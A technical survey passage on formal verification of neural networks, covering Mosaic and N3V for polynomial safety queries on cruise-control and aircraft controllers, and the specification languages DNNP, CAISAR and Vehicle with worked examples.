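Roy and colleagues also point out another drawback of two-copy queries, which is that the verifier cannot share bounds between copies of the same network. If d is always 0 in the monotonicity example, both copies receive the same input and the change in y0 is always 0. But a verifier that treats their ReLUs as unrelated finds only that y0 is at most 1 in the second copy and at least 0 in the first, so its bound on the change is 1. If it had the correspondence between neurons, it could use the much better rule that raising a ReLU's input by d raises its output by between 0 and d. That would limit the change in y0 to between −d and d without any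 splitting. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the relationship visible to the verifier by letting users declare several networks in one query.

A second copy also doubles the number of ReLUs. For an ACAS Xu network, the number rises from 300 to 600, and the number of possible cases from 2^300 to 2^600. Rewriting a network can make verification harder even when the new network computes the same function. Relusplitter, another competition benchmark, does this deliberately by turning networks into equivalent ones with fewer stable neurons.

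Added operators may also exclude some tools. In 2021 Shriver and colleagues listed only five verifiers that could handle skip connections through DNNV, out of 13. Reluplex did not support max-pooling, so Bunel's construction would have needed the ReLU version there. The 2026 results for three tools show how much support can differ:

| Benchmark | Built into the network | Queries | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved | NNV solved |
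|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | Inputs, through a skip connection | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| cersyve | Controller, constraints and dynamics | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| NN4Sys | Comparisons between two inputs, in some queries | 194 | 194 | 163 | 31 |
| ml4acopf | Sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids | 69 | 68 | 40 | 19 |

All three tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries despite the networks' skip connections, as did six other tools. The larger differences on ml4acopf are consistent with weaker support for nonlinear operators, but the benchmarks also differ in size and structure. For example, some NN4Sys networks have 37 million parameters, while cersyve networks have at most 4,000.

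Finally, the rewriting must be correct. The user can detect a false counterexample by running the original network, which for a two-copy query means running it once on (x0, x1) and once on (x0 + d, x1). The user can't check an unsat verdict this way. For example, if a user passes x0 to the output through max(0, x0) but the region includes negative values of x0, the added output is 0 for all of them. A query that requires this output to be negative then returns unsat even if the original network has a counterexample.

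Tools can also introduce errors when they translate a counterexample back. Agate, a new verifier from David Shriver, DNNV's lead developer, combines the network and the query into a single model. In the 2026 competition, it had 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Shriver attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them after the search.

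## Checking polynomial properties with linear verifiers

A verifier can replace a product in the query with linear conditions instead of moving it into the network. Mosaic, an algorithm that Teuber and colleagues published in 2024, does this for polynomial queries with any arrangement of "and" and "or". It splits each query into normalized linear queries, passes them to an ordinary verifier, and checks any resulting counterexamples against the original query. N3V, their implementation of Mosaic, uses nnenum as the linear verifier.

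### The cruise-control condition

In the cruise-control example, let p be the gap to the car in front and v the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the car is closing in. The network takes p and v as inputs and outputs a, the rate at which v changes. A positive a slows the approach, and full braking is a = B. The network outputs a new value of a at least every T seconds. The experiments use B = 100 and T = 0.1.

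A state counts as safe if full braking can still prevent a collision:

p > 0 and 2B·p ≥ v².

In a safe state, the network may choose any a that satisfies this condition:

```
a = B
or  ( a = 0  and  2B·(p + T·v) > v² )
or  ( −B ≤ a ≤ B
      and  2B·(p + T·v + T²·a/2) > (v + T·a)²
      and  (v + T·a < 0  or  v > 0  or  v² < 2·a·p) )
```

Full braking is always allowed, but any other choice must leave enough room to brake at the next decision. After T seconds, the gap is p + T·v + T²·a/2 and its rate of change is v + T·a, so the inequality in the fourth line requires the next state to be safe too.

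The last line rules out a collision in the time between two decisions. If the gap is still shrinking at the end of the interval, or is growing at the start, it is smallest at one of the two ends, where the other conditions keep it positive. Otherwise its smallest value is p − v²/(2a), which the last line requires to be positive.

Suppose the gap is 5 and the car is closing at speed 25. This state is safe, since 2·100·5 = 1000 is more than 25² = 625. But if the car held its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap would shrink to 2.5 and the state would be unsafe, since 2·100·2.5 = 500 is less than 625. Solving the inequality for a shows that the network must output a value above about 21.6.

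The query is satisfied by a safe state in which the network's choice is not allowed. Negating the three alternatives gives three groups joined by "and", which contain more "and"s and "or"s. The query contains squares from the stopping distance. It also contains products of an input and the output, such as a·p, which make some of its atoms both mixed and nonlinear.

### From one decision to an unlimited trip

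If this query is unsat, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip lasts. The method behind this guarantee, which Teuber and colleagues call VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), combines two proofs.

The first proof is about the car's motion and uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It shows that if the car starts in a safe state, takes any allowed action and drives for up to T seconds, it does not collide and ends in a safe state. The model is a control envelope, meaning that it does not specify which allowed action the controller takes.

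The second proof is the unsat verdict, which shows that the network chooses only allowed actions in safe states. A result about one step then extends to any number of steps, as with the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a smaller example. A car starts at a position p > 0, and its controller sets the velocity v directly. If p + T·v > 0, the car will still have a positive position T seconds later. The query is p > 0 and p + T·v ≤ 0. It is linear, so this case does not need Mosaic.

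Users can prove an envelope with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, or take one from the control literature. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a third option, which is to compute an envelope by reachability analysis and then prove it in the same logic.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. In the cruise-control model, the car in front keeps a constant speed, the brakes deliver full power, and the network decides at least once every T seconds. The guarantee also requires the trip to start in a safe state. Users can limit the model to the values on which they trained the network, but then the guarantee covers only trips that stay within those values.

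A sat verdict shows that the network left the envelope, but not necessarily that its action was harmful, because an envelope can forbid harmless actions.

### Linear bounds on a product

The property y0·y1 ≤ 1.2 of the example network illustrates how Mosaic handles a product. The query is y0·y1 > 1.2 over the unit square, where y0 lies between 0 and 1 and y1 between 0 and 2.

Since y0 is at most 1, the product is at most y1. Since y1 is at most 2, the product is also at most 2·y0. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy

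y1 > 1.2 and 2·y0 > 1.2.

A linear verifier can check these conditions, and it finds inputs that meet both, such as (1, 0.3), where y0 is 0.7 and y1 is 1.3. But their product is only 0.91, so this counterexample is spurious, meaning it satisfies the approximation but not the original query.

Splitting the range of y1 at 1 solves the problem. Where y1 ≤ 1, the product is at most y1 and therefore at most 1. Where y1 ≥ 1, neither 1 − y0 nor y1 − 1 is negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out gives

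y0·y1 ≤ y0 + y1 − 1.

The sum y0 + y1 never exceeds 2 on the unit square, so the product is again at most 1. It cannot reach 1.2 in either case, so the query is unsat.

Mosaic constructs its bounds with OVERT, an earlier algorithm that encloses a nonlinear function between piecewise linear ones. For example, the cruise-control condition p ≥ v²/(2B), for v between 0 and 100, holds whenever

(v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5) or (v > 50 and p ≥ 50).

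This is an under-approximation, because it implies the original condition but misses some states that satisfy it. The conditions y1 > 1.2 and 2·y0 > 1.2 together form an over-approximation, which includes every state that satisfies the original condition and some that don't. Mosaic needs both kinds because a query can negate an atom, and negation turns an under-approximation into an over-approximation.

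Bounds on expressions with several variables can contain the maximum of two linear functions. Teuber and colleagues replace this maximum with an upper bound, which is a weighted average of the two functions plus a constant. For max(x0 − x1, x1 − x0) on the unit square, both weights are one half and the constant is 1, so the two functions cancel and the upper bound is 1.

Mosaic keeps the nonlinear atoms in the query and adds two implications for each one: the atom implies its over-approximation, and its under-approximation implies the atom. Both implications hold throughout the given range, so adding them doesn't change the query's solutions.

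Mosaic adds these statements once, before it splits the query into cases. If it approximated y0·y1 > 1.2 in one case and y0·y1 ≤ 1.2 in another, the two approximations would overlap, and the verifier would search the overlap twice.

### Splitting the query into tiles

General logic solvers often handle complicated combinations of "and" and "or" with DPLL(T), a method NeuralSAT also uses. The solver chooses which atoms are true so that the whole formula holds, then checks whether these choices are consistent as statements about numbers. Each set of choices that passes is a conjunction that a neural network verifier could check.

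However, many of these conjunctions share an input region, so a verifier such as nnenum would recompute the same set of outputs for each one.

Mosaic avoids this by searching in two stages. It first chooses which linear input conditions hold, which defines one region of inputs, called an azulejo or tile. It then collects all the combinations of output and mixed conditions that are possible on that tile. The tile and these combinations form one linear, normalized query. Tiles never overlap, because any two differ on at least one input condition. In an example from the paper, seven unsafe regions belong to three tiles, so the verifier runs three times instead of seven.

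The query y0·y1 > 1.2 has a single tile, the unit square. Splitting at y1 = 1 gives two alternatives for the outputs. The first requires both y1 ≤ 1 and y1 > 1.2, which is impossible, so Mosaic drops it before calling the verifier. A split on an input, such as v ≤ 50, would create two tiles.

Teuber and colleagues counted the cases for their own queries. The first column of numbers shows how many conjunctions satisfy the "and" and "or" structure before any check of the arithmetic. This count is an upper bound on the number of conjunctions a translator like DNNV would generate by multiplying out the query.

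| Query | Conjunctions before arithmetic checks | Conjunctions without contradictions | Queries sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, previous advice "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, previous advice "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from removing contradictions. Mosaic finds them during the search, using about 78,500 arithmetic checks for that query instead of listing all 39 trillion conjunctions. Grouping the remaining conjunctions by tile cuts verifier calls by another factor of about three to six.

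### Checking the candidates exactly

Even with good approximations, some counterexamples from the linear verifier may be spurious. Mosaic checks the candidates exactly instead of refining the approximation and starting again. This works because a ReLU network is linear on any region where none of its ReLUs switches between active and inactive.

We can return to the candidate (1, 0.3), this time without the split at y1 = 1. It lies in the half of the square where x0 ≥ x1, so y0 = x0 − x1 and y1 = x0 + x1. In that half, the inputs that satisfy y1 > 1.2 and 2·y0 > 1.2 form a small triangle with corners (0.9, 0.3), (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4).

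Mosaic substitutes the formulas into the original condition and asks a nonlinear solver whether any input in the triangle satisfies

(x0 − x1)·(x0 + x1) > 1.2.

The left side equals x0² − x1², which is at most 1, so the answer is no. Mosaic can discard the whole triangle at once. After it also discards the mirror-image triangle in the other half of the square, the verdict is unsat. If the threshold were 0.9, the same check would find a real counterexample, such as (1, 0).

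The nonlinear solver's only variables are the network's inputs, no matter how many neurons the network has. N3V uses Z3 as its nonlinear solver.

Mosaic has to examine every region that might contain a counterexample before it can return unsat. nnenum can list all of these regions. With another complete verifier, Mosaic can query for one counterexample, extend it to the surrounding region on which the network is linear, exclude that region and repeat the query. If the property fails, a user can stop at the first real counterexample or continue the search until it has found every unsafe region. Knowing all the unsafe regions is useful for retraining the network or deciding where a backup controller should take over.

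### Where the method is sound and complete

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for polynomial queries on networks with piecewise linear activation functions. This guarantee requires known lower and upper bounds on every input and output, a complete linear verifier, and a nonlinear solver that can decide any polynomial question. In the worst case, algorithms for such questions take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

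Mosaic therefore benefits from keeping that number small. Its worst-case running time grows as 2^(M + N + 2^I) for a query with M atoms and a network with I inputs and N ReLUs. Giving the whole network to the nonlinear algorithm would make it grow as 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). The larger cruise-control network has 2 inputs and 256 ReLUs, so the innermost exponent is 2 instead of 258.

The theory behind VerSAILLE covers more activation functions than Mosaic, and Mosaic covers more than N3V:

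| Activation functions | VerSAILLE | Mosaic | N3V | Can an algorithm always decide the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other piecewise linear functions, such as leaky ReLU and max-pooling | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Piecewise polynomial functions, such as x² | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh and softmax | yes | no | no | not known |

Networks with curved activation functions have no linear formula to substitute in Mosaic's exact check.

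### Three controllers

The cruise-control networks had two or four layers of 64 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues ran N3V on a laptop processor with increasingly fine approximations. They also ran it without any approximation, which leaves all the nonlinear conditions to the exact check.

| Approximation | Two layers | Four layers, before retraining | Four layers, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s |
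| Coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s |
| Medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s |
| Fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s |

The coarse approximation helped on all three networks. For the four-layer network before retraining, it reduced spurious regions from 5,658 to 1,889. Finer approximations sometimes made N3V slower, probably because they produce more queries and because the bound for a maximum can become looser.

Before retraining, one of the four-layer network's wrong decisions, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, led to a crash in simulation. About 13% of the retraining runs started in the counterexample regions that N3V had found. After two rounds of retraining, the network made unsafe choices only at gaps below 0.08.

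The second study concerned networks that have six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs each, or 270 in total. These networks advise pilots to climb or descend, whereas the ACAS Xu networks advise turns. The envelope came from an earlier proof about airborne collision avoidance. The queries covered intruders in level flight and contained up to 112 different atoms, nested up to nine levels deep.

| Previous advice | Verdict | Total time | Time to first counterexample | Counterexample regions |
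|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
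| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advises descending at that rate. Six seconds later the two aircraft almost collide.

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the linear approximation alone left spurious counterexamples. An earlier analysis of these networks relied on hand-made linear approximations, which could not have proved this case.

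The two safe verdicts do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", which the earlier proof also left out. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples after both "do not climb" and "do not descend".

In the third study, a network steered an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The paper does not give the network's size. After 1.4 million training steps, the airship completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N3V still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, with concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. Training used uniformly random wind, so the sequences of gusts that lead to a crash almost never occurred. The analysis took 4.1 hours, with a limit of 4 seconds for each exact check. This limit can leave a region undecided, so the analysis loses completeness and some regions are only potentially unsafe.

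These networks are small compared with the image classifiers in robustness benchmarks, but the queries cover the full range of inputs rather than a tiny region around one image. Teuber and colleagues say that contemporary work on such global properties, outside of control, deals with networks of about 100 ReLUs.

### Nonlinear solvers and closed-loop tools

A user could also encode the whole network as constraints and pass them to a nonlinear solver together with the query. Teuber and colleagues tried this with six solvers on the four-layer cruise-control networks, and none determined whether the networks were safe. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT were still running after 12 hours, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. N3V took 87 seconds to find the original network unsafe and 124 seconds to prove the retrained one safe outside the remaining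 small gaps.

N3V also uses Z3 for its exact checks. Z3 fails on a problem with 256 ReLUs but works well on many problems with two variables, so Mosaic's advantage comes from dividing up the work, not from a stronger nonlinear solver.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes another way to handle nonlinear constraints. The method encloses each real number in an interval and solves the constraints over those intervals, mainly to prevent rounding errors.

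Closed-loop tools analyse the car's motion directly. Teuber and colleagues tested four tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP, a competition for such tools, on 0.009% of the states that N3V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, a single control step. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict. The comparison favours N3V in one respect, because N3V starts from a finished proof about the car's motion, while the other tools have to analyse that motion themselves.

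The team also tried to use NNV to get a guarantee with no time limit, by checking that the car never leaves the set of safe states. NNV supports only linear regions, so they had to approximate the curved edge of this set and leave out a strip of states along it. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, even though it has real counterexamples. Wrong decisions are most likely to be dangerous near the edge, so leaving out those states defeats the purpose of the check.

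Closed-loop tools have developed since then. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a competition that applied CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach to 12 benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound for nonlinear systems, but its proofs still cover a fixed number of time steps. Several open-loop verifiers can now handle nonlinear cruise-control queries, which Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition. N3V did not take part in that competition.

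### Highway driving

In 2025 Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE and N3V to neural networks that drive a car on a highway. The network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and the car in front can also brake and accelerate. For the first network they tested, N3V found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours.

The team then ran simulations from inputs in these regions and observed 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. There were fewer crashes than regions, which makes sense because the envelope guards against the worst behaviour of the other car, and a simulation may not produce that behaviour.

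A second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, was trained in traffic where emergency stops were more common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front, but N3V found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

An unsafe network may still be usable with a monitor that checks each action against the envelope during driving and brakes if the action is not allowed. In test runs with a braking car in front, the first network crashed 99.6% of the time without the monitor and never with it.

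The team also found differences between the proved model and the simulator. According to the specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the simulator's default configuration it only lowered a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore speed up to 15 when the network output "brake". The team switched to a configuration that matched the specification before training their networks.

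Some simulated crashes happened even when the car braked as hard as it could, in states where the proof rules this out. These crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

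## Specification languages that compile to verifier queries, 2021 to 2025

With VerSAILLE, a user states a requirement as a formula about a car, and Mosaic derives the queries. Most other verifiers expected a VNN-LIB 1.0 file, which users had to write by hand or generate with their own script. Three projects, DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle, built languages on top of the query formats, so that the user writes a short property and a compiler turns it into queries.

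### The 2025 critique of VNN-LIB 1.0

Cordeiro and colleagues listed the format's faults in 2025. An example of each shows what they mean:

- A query can refer to only one network, so a user can't ask whether a compressed copy of a network gives nearly the same outputs as the original.
- Hidden neurons have no names. In the example network h0 and h1 are never both positive, but a VNN-LIB 1.0 file cannot state this.
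- The user has to negate the property by hand, as in the earlier file for the property y0 ≤ 1.1.
- Files are long. Robustness takes one line of mathematics, but the file for an image classifier runs to a couple of thousand lines.
- The format has no formal syntax or meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool reads or writes it correctly. ONNX has the same weakness. Its documentation explains convolution in one sentence, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".
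- A file cannot refer to a dataset. To check robustness around 10,000 training images, a user needs 10,000 regions, with the pixel values of each image copied into the bounds.

Datasets matter because no formula describes the inputs a network will receive in practice. Specifications usually use a small region around each training example instead, and training sets can contain hundreds of millions of examples.

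Developers of CAISAR and Vehicle co-wrote the critique, so they were also arguing for their own tools. In the 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues repeat several of the criticisms, but four of the report's authors also co-wrote the critique. VNN-LIB 2.0 later fixed many of the faults the critique describes.

### DNNV's language, CAISAR and Vehicle

DNNV's property language, DNNP, is embedded in Python. A property file can import ordinary Python packages, so it can load a dataset with the code the developers used for training. The user writes the property with functions such as `Forall`, `Implies`, `And` and `Or`. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, robustness means that `argmax`, the position of the highest score, is the same for the original image and the changed one.

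*Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the Vehicle language, criticizes DNNP for having no types and depending on how Python behaves. These limitations make DNNP hard to connect to theorem provers or to use from languages such as C++.

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, uses WhyML, the typed language of the Why3 program-verification platform. *CAISAR* (2022) gives trust as one reason for this choice, since several verification platforms already relied on WhyML. According to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2024), the tool could write VNN-LIB files from June 2023, compute with vectors and datasets from December 2023, and handle several networks in one property from June 2024.

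Vehicle has its own language, whose types include array dimensions. If a network has two outputs, numbered 0 and 1, and the user asks for output 2, the compiler reports an error before any verifier runs. Vehicle can also use the same specification file to produce a loss function, which measures how badly a network violates the property during training, and to export a verified property to Agda, a theorem prover (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*, 2024). *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the export to other provers.

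The languages reach different verifiers:

| Language | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| DNNP | Reluplex, Planet, BaB, BaBSB, MIPVerify, Neurify, Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet and four methods from ERAN |
| CAISAR | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum; SAVer, for support vector machines; AIMOS, a testing tool; the logic solvers cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo |
| Vehicle | Marabou directly; potentially others through VNN-LIB 2.0 files |

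### Compiling a robustness property

Suppose the example network is a classifier that chooses between class 0 and class 1, and the higher of y0 and y1 wins. Its inputs come from two sensors with readings from 0 to 10, and the surrounding program divides each reading by 10. The user has two example readings, (5, 2.5) and (0.5, 9), which both belong to class 1. The property is that if neither sensor's reading changes by more than 1, the network still chooses class 1. In Vehicle, the user could write:

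```
type Reading = Tensor Rat [2]

@network
f : Reading -> Tensor Rat [2]

@dataset
examples : Tensor Rat [2, 2]

@parameter
epsilon : Rat

scale : Reading -> Reading
scale u = foreach i . (u ! i) / 10

allowed : Reading -> Reading -> Bool
allowed u p = forall i .
  0 <= u ! i <= 10 and
  p ! i - epsilon <= u ! i <= p ! i + epsilon

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [2]
robust = foreach k . forall u .
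  allowed u (examples ! k) =>
    f (scale u) ! 1 > f (scale u) ! 0
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with fixed dimensions, and `Rat` stands for rational numbers. The symbol `!` selects an entry, and `foreach` builds a tensor one entry at a time. The user supplies the network file, the examples and the value of epsilon (1 here) when running the compiler.

Once the compiler has the dataset, `foreach k` produces one property per example. The compiler also knows that a reading has two entries, so it replaces `forall i` with separate bounds for u0 and u1. It can't do the same with `forall u`, which covers infinitely many readings. For the first example, the property is now:

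for every u with 4 ≤ u0 ≤ 6 and 1.5 ≤ u1 ≤ 3.5, output 1 of f(u/10) is greater than output 0.

The compiler negates this and records the negation, so that it can interpret the verdict correctly later.

The query still mentions u, which is not an input of the network. In SMT-LIB, the compiler could declare u0 and u1 as extra variables, but VNN-LIB allows only the network's own inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how Vehicle removes the others. It introduces x for the network's input, notes that x = u/10, solves this for u = 10·x, and substitutes the result everywhere:

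```
0.4  ≤ x0 ≤ 0.6
0.15 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.35
y1 ≤ y0
```

The expression `f (scale u)` occurs twice in the property, so the compiler at first creates two applications of the network. It merges them when it finds that their inputs are equal. Without this merge, the verifier would have to analyse two copies of the network.

Solving for the user's variables can be slow. Standard Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n³ steps for n variables, which is almost half a billion for an image of 784 pixels. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole tensor at once, and solves for entries separately only if that fails. In tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time for the robustness and monotonicity properties grew linearly with the number of inputs. Without whole-tensor solving, the robustness property soon took impractically long to compile. All ten ACAS Xu properties, written in real-world units,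 compile in about half a second.

Conditionals need another step. Suppose class 1 must win by more than 0.2 when u0 ≥ u1, and by any amount otherwise. The user can write this as

y1 > y0 + (if u0 ≥ u1 then 0.2 else 0).

The compiler first moves the `if` outside the comparison, which gives two comparisons, one for each case. After negation, a counterexample must satisfy one of these conditions:

```
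u0 ≥ u1  and  y1 ≤ y0 + 0.2
u0 < u1  and  y1 ≤ y0
```

When a property splits into two parts, each becomes a separate query, and the property holds only if both queries are unsat. According to Vehicle's manual, `if`, "and" under a "for all", and "or" under a "there exists" are likely to increase the number of queries. The ten ACAS Xu properties produce 42 queries.

For the original property, without the conditional, the verifier returns unsat on the first example. The difference y1 − y0 is twice the smaller input, so it is at least 0.3 in this region. On the second example, x0 can be 0, and the verifier finds the input (0, 0.9), where both scores are 0.9. Vehicle converts this back into the sensor reading (0, 9) and reports that the first entry of `robust` is true and the second is false.

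Vehicle stores the queries in a tree, joined by "and" and "or", and evaluates the tree once it has the verdicts. For example, a user might want to check that y0 never exceeds 1 on the unit square and that some input there makes y1 at least 1.9. The first part needs an unsat verdict on y0 > 1, and the second needs a sat verdict on y1 ≥ 1.9. Vehicle can combine the two verdicts because it recorded that it had negated only the first part.

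A mistake in the compiler could still produce the wrong query. Daggitt and colleagues report an Agda proof that compiling Vehicle's core language to queries preserves its meaning. The later paper on the VNN-LIB compiler gives an informal argument for its algorithm and leaves a full formal proof to future work.

### Moving calculations into the network instead

CAISAR would instead move the division by 10 into the network, so the query can keep the sensor readings as inputs. It first evaluates whatever it can, such as constants and dataset values, then adds the remaining calculations to the network as extra layers and writes a new ONNX file.

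In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) wrote the ten ACAS Xu properties in the original units, let CAISAR add layers that rescale the inputs and outputs, and compared verifiers' results with those for the usual rescaled files. PyRAT proved six properties in the rescaled files but only two in the original units, and timed out on the rest. nnenum gave the same answers on seven and crashed on three because of a known bug in its ONNX reader. Marabou's Python interface wrongly reported counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9, which it had proved in the rescaled files.

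Part of the slowdown comes from the new layers, in which CAISAR splits the input into single numbers and handles each separately, while verifiers work best on large arrays. When Vehicle can solve the equations, it avoids this slowdown and leaves the network file unchanged.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey write that DNNV and CAISAR allow only a single application of a single network, but this is no longer true of CAISAR. In one example from Alberti and colleagues, one network receives a slightly changed input and passes its output to a second network, whose answer must not change. CAISAR could express this property, but nnenum and PyRAT both timed out after an hour. Only Marabou's Python interface returned a result, showing that the property fails. Another property required two networks to agree to within 0.125 on every valid input, and no verifier proved or disproved it.

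### What compilation cannot remove

Some properties do not reduce to satisfiability queries at all. Consider this one for the example network:

for every input x in the unit square, there is another input z in the square, within 0.2 of x on each coordinate, whose y0 is at least 0.1 higher.

The property fails at (1, 0), where y0 already has its maximum value of 1. To show this, a verifier has to find x and then prove that no nearby z is good enough. That proof is itself a complete verification problem, and the verifier may have to repeat it for every x it tries.

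With a satisfiability query, a verifier can only search for x and z together, so it would look for two nearby points where y0 at z is less than 0.1 above y0 at x. The pair x = (0, 0) and z = (0.1, 0.1) satisfies this, since y0 is 0 at both, but it doesn't disprove the property because a different z might work for the same x.

Logicians call this quantifier alternation, because "there exists" appears inside "for every". A "not for every" inside a "for every" is also an alternation, because it means that an exception exists. Joining a "for every" statement and a separate "there exists" statement with "and" causes no problem, as in the property about y0 and y1 above.

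Users can sometimes remove an alternation by naming the second input. For example, "for every t between 0 and 1, some input in the unit square gives y0 = t" contains an alternation. The input (t, 0) always works, so the user can instead state "for every t, the input (t, 0) gives y0 = t". With x1 = 0, the negation consists of two ordinary queries, y0 < x0 and y0 > x0, and both are unsat. If either were sat, the user would know only that this choice of input was wrong.

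Nonlinear conditions also survive compilation, so the verifier still has to deal with any square or product.

| Language | "For every … there exists …" | Nonlinear conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DNNP | Published grammar has "for all" but no "there exists" | Translation assumes linear inequalities |
| CAISAR | Not directly supported | Moves only linear arithmetic into the network |
| Vehicle, with Marabou | Error | Error |
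| Vehicle, with VNN-LIB 2.0 | Error | Passes on conditions over the user's variables, for verifiers that support them |

Vehicle also tries to explain its errors. Some specifications are more than 300 lines long, so a user may not know where a quantifier alternation or a product came from. To find the cause, the compiler checks the file a second time, with types that record whether each expression is linear and which quantifiers it contains.

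With VNN-LIB 2.0, Vehicle still needs to solve for the user's variables. If the network's input is u·u, a compiler that can solve only linear equations stops with an error. A more powerful equation solver would let the compiler accept more such transformations.

### The embedding gap

People state requirements about cars, aircraft and sentences, but a verifier can only check requirements about lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting them the "embedding gap". An embedding is the function that turns the real object into the network's input.

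For physical measurements, a compiler can often bridge the gap. In the main example from Daggitt and colleagues, a network steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind, using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. They proved in Agda that the car stays on the road if

−1.25 < c + 2·s − r < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. Here c is the network's output, s the current reading and r the previous one. The proof assumes that the wind never changes by more than 1 per time step and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

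The network receives (s + 4)/8 and (r + 4)/8 instead of metres. Vehicle works out that both inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and creates two queries, one for each way to leave the permitted range:

```
y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25
y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75
```

An engineer can check the condition in metres, but would struggle to recognise it in these two lines. Both lines are also mixed constraints. After Marabou showed that both queries were unsat, Vehicle exported the result to Agda to complete the proof about the car. Agda accepts this result without checking it, but Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network and replaces the file.

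The gap is wider for discrete objects. Suppose an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The exact condition is x = 0 or x = 1, but many such inputs would produce too many cases, so users often write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. An unsat verdict still covers both answers, but a counterexample at x = 0.97 corresponds to neither.

Sentences are even harder. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses a small classifier that receives each sentence as an embedding of 30 numbers. Its 1,080 instances use boxes around these embeddings, and the classifier should give the same class throughout each box.

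Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain how to build such boxes. In one example, a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, as proposed laws would require. They take one such question, generate variants with typing errors, different words or phrasing, and convert each to a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each position in the list, the box runs from the smallest value to the largest. If embeddings had only two numbers and the variants were (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), the box would run from 0.2 to 0.6 for the first number and from 0.5 to 0.7 for the second.

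Most points in such a box, perhaps including the corner (0.6, 0.7), are not the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers all these points, but it is of little use if new phrasings of the question fall outside the box. A larger box includes more phrasings but makes the property harder to prove. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from variants included more new phrasings and made the property easier to prove than fixed-size cubes around single sentences did. Rotating the boxes to fit the variants more closely also helped.

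A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. One of the questions is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When the team asked a language model to rephrase it, the model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this rephrasing lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The error is in the requirement, since the query encodes it correctly and the verifier's verdict is right.

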